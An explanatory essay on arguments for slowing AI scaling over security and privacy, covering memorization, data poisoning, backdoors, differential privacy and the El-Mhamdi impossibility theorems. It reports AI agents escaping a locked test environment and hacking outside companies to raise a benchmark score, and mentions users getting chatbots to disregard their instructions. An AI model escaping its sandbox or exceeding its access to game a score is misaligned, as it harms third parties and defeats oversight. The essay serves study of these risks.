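# Slowing the race to build ever larger AI models: the case from security and privacy

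## What does it mean to slow down on security and privacy grounds?

Since 2021 some researchers have argued that developers should stop building ever larger AI models, or slow down, because nobody knows how to make such models secure or keep them from giving away personal data. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also called for a slower pace, but for different reasons. AI agents at OpenAI had broken into outside companies' computers, and models were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. The two groups mean different things by "security" and "slowing down", and a rule that addresses one group's concerns may do nothing about the other's.

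### How developers make a large model, and why they enlarge it

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. It writes by adding a likely word and repeating the calculation. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, set during training. A training program compares the model's guess at the next word with the word that actually followed, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this through all the training data. Engineers don't write grammar or geography into the model by hand. Developers call the finished file of parameters the weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

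Much of the training text comes from ordinary people. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained their models on 20.3 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Google's PaLM drew half of its training text from social media conversations, 27% from web pages, 13% from books and 4% from Wikipedia, according to El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper).

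Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. "Scale" means parameters, data and compute together, while "size" usually means only the parameter count, written *d*.

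Developers have kept enlarging all three because the returns were predictable. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. With enough data, the loss followed a smooth curve:

$$L(d) = \left(\frac{d_c}{d}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here *d_c* is a constant fitted to the measurements. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The curves for data and compute had the same shape, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. Enlarging only the model or only the data soon brought diminishing returns. To avoid them, a model eight times as large needed roughly five times as much data.

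Five per cent for a doubling is a small gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, likewise says that large increases in compute yield only modest reductions in loss, and cautions that such curves hold locally and are not universal laws. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, using the 2020 exponent. But a company could estimate that return before it spent the money, and better prediction improved performance on tasks that customers cared about. The training compute of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper, now runs Anthropic and is among those asking for a slower pace.

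### What can go wrong with the data

Training is meant to store general patterns in a model's parameters, but it also stores some specific passages, which researchers call memorization. Suppose a tennis club once put a member's home address on its website, and the page went into the training data. A user who asks the model where that person lives may get the address, even years after the club took the page down. Getting a model to output memorized text is called extraction. Membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, reveals less text but can do as much harm. If a model was trained on cancer patients' files, anyone who works out that a woman's record was among them learns that she had cancer.

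In data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. A restaurant owner who posts several hundred fake reviews, for example, may get a model trained on them to recommend the restaurant. The fakes are harder to spot because sincere reviewers also disagree with one another. Researchers call such differences between users' data "heterogeneity." El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of the greatest tennis player of all time, where one user will write Federer and another Djokovic.

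A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger. A model that sorts job applications might judge them fairly but always pass any that contain a certain odd phrase. A tester who does not know the phrase sees nothing wrong. The trading firm Jane Street trained backdoors into three language models and set aside $50,000 for the best attempts at finding the triggers. It said in a sponsor's notice on the Dwarkesh podcast's page that it was not sure anyone could find them.

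The main mathematical defence against leaks is differential privacy. Suppose a firm with 100 employees publishes its average salary every month. The average is $50,000 in May, then one person leaves and it is $49,600 in June. Anyone can work out the total payroll for each month and subtract to find that the person who left earned $89,600. If the firm adds a random error of about a thousand dollars to each published average, the subtraction no longer reveals that salary, but the average is still accurate enough for most purposes. Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data, or one record, barely changes what training produces. A number called epsilon limits the size of that change. A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

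### Three meanings of "security"

Leaks and poisoning concern what passes between the training data and the model. People who worry about security may instead be worried that someone could use the model to attack other people's systems, that the model could attack those systems without being told to, or that a thief could copy its weights.

Attacks on other systems stopped being hypothetical in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports two disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which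 hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test.

A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A small model trained on hospital letters may reveal patients' names but be useless to a hacker. A model trained under strict differential privacy may reveal nobody's record but still write working attack code, and differential privacy would not stop an employee from stealing the weights. Theft makes the other problems worse, since the thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring and can search it for personal data at leisure. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, pose a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, warns that nobody can recall such a model once it is released and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

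### Size, capability or release

A limit on model size caps the parameters, the data or the compute. It is usually a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, which makes the rule fairly easy to apply.

A limit on capability restricts what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software, so someone has to test for that ability. A limit on release lets the developer train a model but holds back the product. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Any of these limits can be a moratorium, which halts an activity until a set date or until some condition is met. Pacing is milder because it lets development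 continue but limits how fast capabilities advance, so that safeguards can keep up.

For years size and capability rose together, so it mattered little which one a proposal limited. It matters more now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra compute while the model works on an answer, rather than from size alone. A cap on parameters would not limit the extra training or compute. Limits on release would also miss models kept for internal use. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company had never meant to release. Testing before release would therefore not have caught it.

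### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the calls of 2026

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (March 2021) asked of language models, "How big is too big?" The models had grown from BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, to Switch-C in 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. Switch-C had about 4,600 times as many parameters as BERT but less than 50 times as much training data.

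"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objects mainly to the energy and money that training consumes, and to undocumented web data that carries the prejudices of the people who write most online. It gives privacy one paragraph, which notes that larger models had proved more susceptible than smaller ones to a known method of extracting personal information. It adds that even when the information is already public, collecting it and providing another way to find it can do further harm.

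Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to assemble only as much data as they could document, to consider possible failures before building anything, and to back off from "the path of ever larger" models. They did not ask for a ban. Their low opinion of what language models can do has held up poorly. They held that such systems succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize math problems. Their point about privacy does not depend on that opinion, because a more capable model can leak an address just as easily.

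In 2022, El-Mhamdi and colleagues gave security and privacy as the main reason to slow the race to larger models, arguing that high accuracy may be incompatible with both.

The best-known call to slow down is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. As reasons, the letter cited propaganda, job losses, and machines that might one day outnumber and replace people. It did not cite personal data, and it touched on model theft only in asking for ways to track leaked models.

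It was a little unclear what the pause would have limited. The letter described the limit in terms of power, but in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) the institute referred to "models larger than GPT-4" and suggested a threshold of training compute, saying that most researchers considered compute a good proxy for power. The institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

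In 2026 the demand came from inside the companies. On 4 June Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated way to pause because it was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that securing and monitoring such systems would then matter much more. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government, as Nolan reports, to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further. Axios quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on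 "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Amodei (2026) followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wants companies to slow the growth of capability without halting training, because recursive self-improvement had sped up since the summer and because a more capable swarm of agents could repeat the Hugging Face break-in on a catastrophic scale. Neither reason concerns personal data, and a company could follow the advice while training a larger model than before, as long as it took the time to make that model safe. Amodei also thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

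Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the developer SpaceXAI, all publicly endorsed the essay within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise the effort was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they bind. Berkowitz (2026) reports the exchange in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* and adds that it was not yet clear whether the four agreed on what "slow" means.

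## Why do some researchers say a very large model cannot be made secure?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that a highly accurate language model cannot also be private and secure. They treat training as averaging what very many different people have written. Two theorems limit how accurately anyone can average such contributions, one when each person's share must stay hidden and the other when some contributors lie. If they are right, better engineering won't remove the conflict, and developers will have to accept less accurate models.

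The theorems are sound, apart from a condition missing from one of them. The main weaknesses are how error is measured and how much the worst case differs from real text.

In the paper's original abstract, from September 2022, the authors wrote only that current knowledge suggests such a conflict, and they called for slowing the race to larger models. They revised the paper in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, but left its two theorems unchanged. In the title, they replaced "security" with "safety" and "very large foundation models" with "large AI models". The new abstract makes a stronger claim, that the impossibility is fundamental, but limits it to models that are both secure and "arbitrarily accurate". It omits the sentence about slowing the race, though both versions of the paper end with a call for a moratorium.

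In a footnote to both versions of the paper, the authors write that it had "long been stalled by Google's approval system" because of one author's second affiliation. They offer this as an example of companies shaping what their researchers publish, but it doesn't affect whether the paper's argument holds.

### From people's text to an average

The argument starts from the claim that a model must be large to be accurate, which fits the scaling curves of 2020. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also use Alan Turing's figure of 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain to estimate the size needed. If only 1% of those synapses are essential to conversation, a model that converses as well as a person might need 10¹³ parameters. This is a guess, because nobody knows how many parameters would match one synapse. The claim that accuracy requires size has also weakened since 2022, because developers now rely less on size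 alone to improve their models.

Large models need a lot of text, and carefully checked text is scarce. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words. All the world's books, at about 100 million titles of 100,000 words each, come to 10¹³ words, and many of the books are unreliable. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in ten years, a hundred times as many as in all the books. So a developer who wants more text will turn to what ordinary people write on public websites, in emails or on phone keyboards. Some of that text is private, and some comes from fake accounts.

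People's writing also differs, partly because they disagree about subjects such as tennis players or vaccines, and would still disagree however much they wrote. Another reason is that each person writes little compared with the size of the model. Someone who types 300 words a day for ten years produces about a million words, while a large model may have a trillion parameters. Even two people with identical views and habits would therefore produce samples that move the model toward different parameter values.

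To see where averaging comes in, suppose there are *N* users, numbered from 1 to *N*, and a model with *d* parameters. For each user *n*, the training program works out how the parameters should change to predict that user's text better. The result is a list of *d* numbers, one per parameter, which mathematicians call a vector and which is written *x_n* here. (It is a rescaled form of what engineers call a gradient.) The program then moves the parameters according to the average of these vectors,

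$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\left(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N\right),$$

and repeats the process many times. In a toy model with two parameters and three users, the vectors might be (4, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). Their average is (1, 1), so both parameters move by the same amount, although no user asked for that.

This average can leak secrets, and a liar can distort it. Some researchers also argue that secure training is at least as hard as secure averaging, because averaging is itself a training problem. If each user's loss is the squared distance between the parameters and that user's vector, the parameters with the lowest total loss are the average of the users' vectors. A method that could train every possible model securely could therefore also average securely. So if no method can average securely, no method can train every possible model securely.

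A liar on the internet can post false text but cannot send the training program a false vector. In earlier work, three of the same researchers and a fourth proved that, for two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression, a user can do about as much damage with false data as with false vectors. Nobody has proved the same for large language models.

### The limit on privacy

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the standard definition of differential privacy. Let *M* be a method that takes everyone's vectors and returns an estimate of their average, with some random noise added. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

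$$\Pr[M(\vec{x}) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\vec{x}_{-n}) \in S] + \delta .$$

Here $\vec{x}$ is the collection of all users' vectors, $\vec{x}_{-n}$ is the same collection without user *n*, and *S* is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every collection, every user and every *S*, and also with the two collections swapped. Someone who sees the result then learns little about whether user *n* took part. With ε = 0.1, taking part can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.11, apart from the small allowance δ. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7. With ε = 14, a value reported for Apple's iOS 10, the factor is 1.2 million, so the guarantee gives users almost no protection.

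This definition protects all of a user's text at once. Many researchers instead protect single records, which the authors consider far too weak. Suppose someone mentions an illness in five emails, and the method protects each email with ε = 3. A simple calculation allows a factor of *e*¹⁵, more than 3 million, for the five together. The authors acknowledge that better accounting methods give a lower figure, but protection still weakens quickly as the information is repeated. Even protecting all of a user's text leaves a gap, because other people may reveal the secret. If parents discuss their child's illness by email, removing the child's own data would not keep the illness secret.

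For Theorem 1, suppose that no user's vector is longer than Δ. Then for any (ε, δ)-differentially private method there is some collection of vectors for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|M(\vec{x}) - \bar{x}\big\|^2 \;\ge\; C\cdot\sigma(\varepsilon,\delta)\cdot\frac{d\,\Delta^2}{N^2(\log 2d)^4}.$$

The left side is the error, measured as the squared difference between the estimate and the true average, summed over all *d* coordinates and averaged over the method's random noise. *C* is an unspecified constant, and σ(ε, δ) is a privacy factor that grows as the guarantee gets stronger.

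Most of the formula has a simple explanation. One user can move the average by roughly Δ/*N* in any direction. To hide that user, the method has to add noise of about that size in every direction. There are *d* directions, so the squared errors add up to about *d*Δ²/*N*².

El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapted Theorem 1 from Kattis and Nikolov's *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width* (2016). Kattis and Nikolov needed the logarithm in the bound for irregularly shaped sets of vectors, but they prove the bound without it when the vectors can point in any direction up to a fixed length, as they can here. Ordinary bell-curve noise then comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. So the true limit for this problem is a good deal higher than the one in Theorem 1.

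They also give the privacy factor explicitly:

$$\sigma(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{0.5\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ this is about 7.3. A bound on the squared error contains its square, which is about 53.

Finally, their bound applies only when the required accuracy is high enough, a condition missing from Theorem 1. A method that ignores the data and always answers zero is perfectly private and never wrong by more than Δ, so no valid lower bound on the squared error can exceed Δ². But with a trillion parameters and 100 users, and with the constant and the privacy factor both equal to 1, the formula in Theorem 1 gives more than 150 times Δ², so it needs to be capped at about Δ².

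El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their conclusion on the case where users' vectors vary independently in every coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1. A typical vector then has length √*d*. Substituting Δ² = *d* into the formula, and ignoring the logarithm and the privacy factor, gives a squared error of at least about *d*²/*N*². This is small only if *N* is much larger than *d*. A model with trillions of parameters would therefore need many trillions of users, but there are only about 8 billion people.

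### The limit on resisting liars

Theorem 2 is about poisoning, and it requires no privacy at all. Suppose *f* of the *N* users are poisoners who may submit any vector no longer than Δ. The aim is to estimate the average of the honest users' vectors without knowing who is honest. According to the theorem, no method can guarantee a squared error of at most

$$\frac{f^2\,\Delta^2}{2(N-f)^2}.$$

The proof can be given through an example in which 1,000 users say who the greatest tennis player is. 999 of them submit a vector of length Δ pointing towards Federer, and one submits a vector of the same length in the opposite direction, towards Djokovic. If the Djokovic fan is the liar, the average of the honest users' vectors points entirely to Federer. If the Djokovic fan is honest and one of the 999 is lying, the honest average is slightly nearer to Djokovic. The data are identical in both cases,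 so any method has to treat them alike. The two possible averages are 2*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*) apart, so a single answer must miss at least one of them by at least half that distance, *f*Δ/(*N* − *f*). Squaring this gives twice the figure in the theorem.

Plain averaging already does nearly this well. If the program rejects or shortens any vector longer than Δ, a fraction *f*/*N* of liars can move the average by at most 2*f*Δ/*N*. In the worst case, then, the best possible defence is only about twice as good as the limit on length alone. But that limit also restricts the harm, since one liar in 1,000 can move the average by at most 0.2% of Δ in any one step.

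El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the same proportion of liars, one in 1,000, in their example of a model with 10¹² parameters. They again set Δ² = *d* and conclude that the squared error cannot be reduced below 10⁶. (The formula in the theorem gives half that, but the proof supports the full figure.) They consider this proportion of liars very optimistic, since Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

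### Is an error of a million large?

A squared error of a million is small in this example because Δ² is 10¹², a million times larger. The estimate is off by a distance of 1,000, while a typical user's vector has length 1,000,000. If the error is spread evenly, each coordinate is off by about 0.001, compared with a typical user's coordinate of about 1.

The table applies the same test to Theorem 1, with a billion users. It sets *C* and the privacy factor to 1 and uses the natural logarithm, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

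| Case, with *d* = 10¹² and Δ² = *d* | Total squared error | Share of Δ² | Typical error per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2, one liar in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| Theorem 1 without the logarithm, *N* = 10⁹ | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| Theorem 1 as stated, *N* = 10⁹ | about 1.6 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | about 0.000001 |

The logarithm alone lowers the bound by a factor of about 640,000. The middle row is fairer to use because Kattis and Nikolov proved that version. Their privacy factor of 53 raises the squared error to 5.3 × 10⁷, which corresponds to an error of about 0.7% of Δ.

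So the conclusion depends on what the error is compared with. Absolute error, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues use, is hard to defend because it changes with the units. Multiplying every vector by ten makes the squared error a hundred times larger, although the problem is the same.

When the error is measured against Δ, the requirement is much weaker than the paper's rule. Leaving out the privacy factor, the privacy error is about √*d*/*N* times Δ, so it is small when *N* is much larger than √*d*. For a trillion parameters, √*d* is one million. A web company with a billion users easily meets the requirement, but a hospital with 10,000 patients would run into trouble at about 100 million parameters, or at a couple of million once the privacy factor is included. The theorem is therefore a more serious obstacle for small, sensitive datasets than for the giant ones the paper focuses on.

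But comparing the error with Δ can understate the harm. The program follows the average of the individual vectors, which may be much shorter than the vectors themselves. According to the paper, this happens towards the end of training, when the model has learned what people have in common and the individual vectors mostly cancel out. Suppose the true average has length 100,000 early in training. An error of 1,000 is then 1% of it and does little harm. If the average later shrinks to 1,000, the error is as large as the average itself, and the model stops improving reliably. I think the average is the right comparison for a single step of training, and it gives the paper's argument some support. Privacy and poisoning limit how good the model can eventually become, though they do not stop it from learning.

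The rule that *N* must exceed *d* is partly right if we compare the privacy error with ordinary sampling error. Even if no noise is added and everyone is honest, the average over a billion people differs a little from the average over everyone who might have been included. The square of this sampling error is about Δ²/*N*, or 1,000 in the example. The privacy error of 1,000,000 is a thousand times larger, and in general it is larger by a factor of *d*/*N*. Having more users than parameters is therefore roughly the condition for privacy to add little to the error, but not the condition for the model to be useful.

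Repeating the process over many training steps makes little difference to privacy. Random noise partly cancels from one step to the next, but every step also reveals a bit more about the users. To compensate, the noise in each step has to grow with the square root of the number of steps (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*), which roughly offsets the gain. Users who lie are a bigger problem, because they can push in the same direction at every step.

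### Worst cases and real text

Both theorems are about the worst case. Theorem 1 shows that for every private method there is some collection of vectors on which it does badly, but it doesn't establish how well the method does on the collection a developer actually has. This matters because accuracy only has to be good on real data, whereas a privacy guarantee should hold for all possible data, since nobody knows in advance whose secret is at stake.

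Theorem 2 has a similar gap. The liars choose their own vectors, but the proof also requires the honest users to be at opposite ends of the range, with nobody in between. The paper reports that poisoning can be defeated when honest users are alike. If most users are honest and each can supply unlimited data from the same source, a known method brings training as close as one likes to a point where the honest data would no longer change the model. The privacy of similar users is also easier to protect, because removing one of them hardly changes the result.

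Real text lies somewhere between these extremes. People complete most sentences in much the same way, and a model learns grammar and the capital of France from text on which nearly everyone agrees. El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress the exceptions, such as sentences about vaccines or politicians. The theorems apply mainly to what differs from person to person. Some of the accuracy at risk is therefore accuracy nobody should want, such as the ability to complete a stranger's home address. Unfortunately, the theorems apply in much the same way to information about a rare disease that only a few patients have written about.

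The number of parameters may also be the wrong measure of size. Li and colleagues started from a conflict between theory and practice. Theory predicted that training with differential privacy would work less well as models grew, with an error proportional to √*d* in the worst case, where *d* is the number of parameters. In practice, when researchers took a large trained model and trained it further on a small dataset with differential privacy (private fine-tuning), it did nearly as well as it did without privacy. Better and larger starting models did better still.

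Their explanation is that most directions in the model's parameter space hardly affect its predictions. For example, a model might have a trillion parameters, but only 100 combinations of those parameters might have much effect on its predictions for the task. The privacy noise would still spread over all trillion directions, but nearly all of it would fall in directions that hardly matter. The estimate of the average could then be far off by the measure used in Theorem 1 while the model's answers are almost unaffected.

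Li and colleagues made this precise. Let *G_k* be the largest part of the gradient that remains after removing the best-chosen *k* directions. If *G_k* falls quickly enough as *k* grows, specifically no slower than *G*₀/*k^c* for some *c* above one half, then the extra loss caused by privacy is at most of the order of

$$G_0\,D\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon N}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)},$$

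where *D* bounds the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. The number of parameters does not appear at all. There is a price, because with *c* = 1 the loss falls only as *N* to the power −2/3, more slowly than the 1/*N* in the usual bound.

They tested the idea on an artificial problem, privately estimating a kind of median, while increasing the number of dimensions. The error kept growing when all dimensions mattered equally, but levelled off when each further dimension mattered less than the one before, even though the gradients still had components in every dimension. They then found that, in real language models during fine-tuning, a few directions accounted for most of the gradient.

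If the same holds for the main training run, it undermines the assumption that Δ grows as √*d*. The argument about size depends on this assumption because Theorem 2 does not contain *d*. If Δ is fixed, the theorem gives the same limit for a model of any size. Size makes poisoning worse in this theorem only if larger models also have longer user vectors, and vectors that vary mainly in a few directions need not get longer as parameters are added.

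However, there are good reasons not to treat the results of Li and colleagues as a refutation. Their proofs cover convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley, but a language model's loss is not convex. Their evidence from language models concerns fine-tuning, where the model has already learned the language and needs only a small adjustment. Training from scratch may well use many more directions. They also protect single records, a level of protection that El-Mhamdi and colleagues reject as too weak. Finally, fine-tuning a model privately does not protect the people whose text was used in the original training run.

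One case suggests that the rule about users and parameters is too strict even for training from scratch. An earlier team trained a small language model on the posts of 763,430 Reddit users, with privacy protection covering all of each user's posts together. The model had 1.35 million parameters, almost twice the number of users, which the rule would forbid. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the two numbers were close, that the model was too small to memorize its data, and that Reddit users write rather alike. If they are right, the outcome depends on how alike the users are and on how the model learns, and the parameter count doesn't measure either.

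They also cite a result on poisoning that depends directly on model size. An attacker who wants a model to fail on one particular input needs to plant only about |*D*|/*d* examples, where |*D*| is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of the model's flexibility that they treat as equal to its number of parameters. They assume that *d* is much larger than |*D*|, so a single planted example might be enough. Developers of language models now tend to use more training data than parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text has 100 tokens for every parameter, so the formula gives around 100 planted examples. That is still very few, but this too is a theoretical limit, and only experiments can show how real models behave.

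### From averaging to language models

Perhaps the largest gap in the argument is the step from averages to language models. A method that can train every possible model securely must be able to average securely, but this doesn't show that securely training one particular kind of model, such as a language model, is as hard as securely averaging.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept in a footnote that particular models might escape the impossibility, for instance a model that learns nothing. They add that there seems to be no clear reason why transformers, the design behind today's language models, would be an exception. This puts the burden of proof on those who say transformers can be secure. That is reasonable for a regulator deciding whether to trust a product, but it does not prove that the impossibility applies to transformers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues have shown that no general-purpose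 method can be both accurate and secure on all data. Anyone who claims to have trained a secure model must therefore explain what about the data or the model makes security possible.

No one seems to have published a formal reply to the paper, but a different impossibility proof did draw a response. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems. The two proofs have little in common mathematically, but the same reply applies here. Engineers need a method that works in the cases that will arise, including those an attacker will look for, rather than in every conceivable case.

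### Why the authors distrust the usual repairs

Attackers are also why El-Mhamdi and colleagues have so little faith in developers' usual repairs for these problems. They call these repairs "alchemical", meaning that the repairs may work but nobody can explain why or say when they will stop working.

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the astronomically large number of questions that a model could be asked. The 2023 version adds that 15% of each day's Google searches have never been made before. It also cites a study of YouTube, which found that searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the obvious phrase would have missed the problem. Similarly, TikTok removed videos with the hashtag #StoptheSteal but missed those with #StoptheStealing.

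Repairs to individual faults may not last either. In 2018 Google corrected its translations from Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, after complaints that the program was guessing people's sex. In 2021 the same fault turned up in translations from Hungarian. These researchers expect the problem to get worse as models grow, since a repair that works on one model may fail on a much larger successor.

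Fine-tuning on better data improves a model's usual behaviour. These researchers accept that it reduces harm, but they worry about unusual situations. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a factual answer much like Wikipedia's when asked who QAnon was. When it was first asked several questions typical of conspiracy forums, it answered the same question as a believer would, so a developer who had tested only the plain question would have missed the problem.

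Developers also give a model written instructions before the user's first message, such as to refuse harmful requests. The researchers discuss this practice only in 2023, when ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had made it common. Users soon found that they could sometimes get around the instructions by telling the chatbot to disregard them. Models then could also take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long conversation the instructions could fall outside that limit.

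A more ambitious idea is to teach a program to recognize sensitive text and remove it before training. The researchers find this promising but see two difficulties. No one yet knows how to build a program that reliably judges what people would want kept private. A secret may also be spread across several people's messages, so that it can be inferred from them together even though no single message reveals it.

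These examples support the claim that the repairs come with no guarantee, but they do not show that the repairs are useless. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to get someone's address protects that person well against a nosy neighbour who tries once or twice, but badly against a criminal who can run a program to ask in a thousand different ways.

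## Do larger models give away more personal data, and can training prevent it?

When researchers train a small and a large model on the same data, the large one memorizes more of it. But developers have also enlarged their datasets. A passage that appears only once in a very large dataset is hard to recover, at least from the models that outsiders can study closely. Training with differential privacy can stop nearly all word-for-word memorization, though so far only in a small model that learned less than others of its size. It does not stop a model from inferring facts about a person from scattered clues.

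### Why accurate models memorize

Memorization is partly a consequence of learning well. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman considered data with a long tail, in which a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. Suppose 200,000 of the million examples in a training set are each the only one of their kind, such as the only page about a certain village. Each of these kinds will probably make up roughly one in a million of the questions that users later ask, so forgetting the village would barely affect accuracy. But forgetting all 200,000 could mean wrong answers to as many as a fifth of the questions. There is no way to know during training which of them will come up again, so the most accurate policy is to memorize them all.

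In 2021, Gavin Brown, Feldman and three colleagues went further by devising tasks in which any highly accurate method has to store nearly everything about many of its examples, including details that turn out to be irrelevant. A single example of a kind doesn't show which details are typical and which are accidental, so the program has to keep both. If the only page about the village also gives the mayor's phone number, the program stores that too.

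These proofs cover artificial tasks, not ordinary English, but they suggest that any measure against memorization will reduce accuracy most on rare subjects. This is roughly what happened when Google trained a model using a privacy-preserving method.

### Does a larger model memorize more?

Early measurements suggested that larger models leak more of their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A year later Carlini and others reported that the share of training passages they could extract rose log-linearly with the number of parameters, the number of times a passage appeared in the data, and the length of the prompt. Log-linearly means that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount.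 If going from 100 million to a billion parameters adds ten percentage points, going from a billion to ten billion adds about ten more.

The models in that comparison were trained on the same data, so the result shows only the effect of increasing model size. Developers usually increase the amount of training data too.

To separate the two, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, first measured how much a model can store. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. Random sequences contain no grammar or facts, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers added sequences, the total a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision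 raised the figure only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, about 500 for each bit the model can hold, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny part of its training data.

Even with this capacity limit, a model can store a lot of personal data, because each item is short. A person's name and address might take about 60 bits, so the same model could hold nearly 500 million such records if it stored nothing else. Any particular passage could therefore be memorized even though the average one is not. The capacity estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and nobody has checked it directly on a frontier model.

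Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real web text, after carefully removing duplicates. The models memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity, then began to rely on general patterns. Larger models memorized more of each passage when the amount of data was fixed, and a given model memorized less of each passage as the data grew. When the dataset was large enough, the researchers could get a model to complete training passages no more often than passages it had never seen, because its correct completions were good guesses rather than memorized text.

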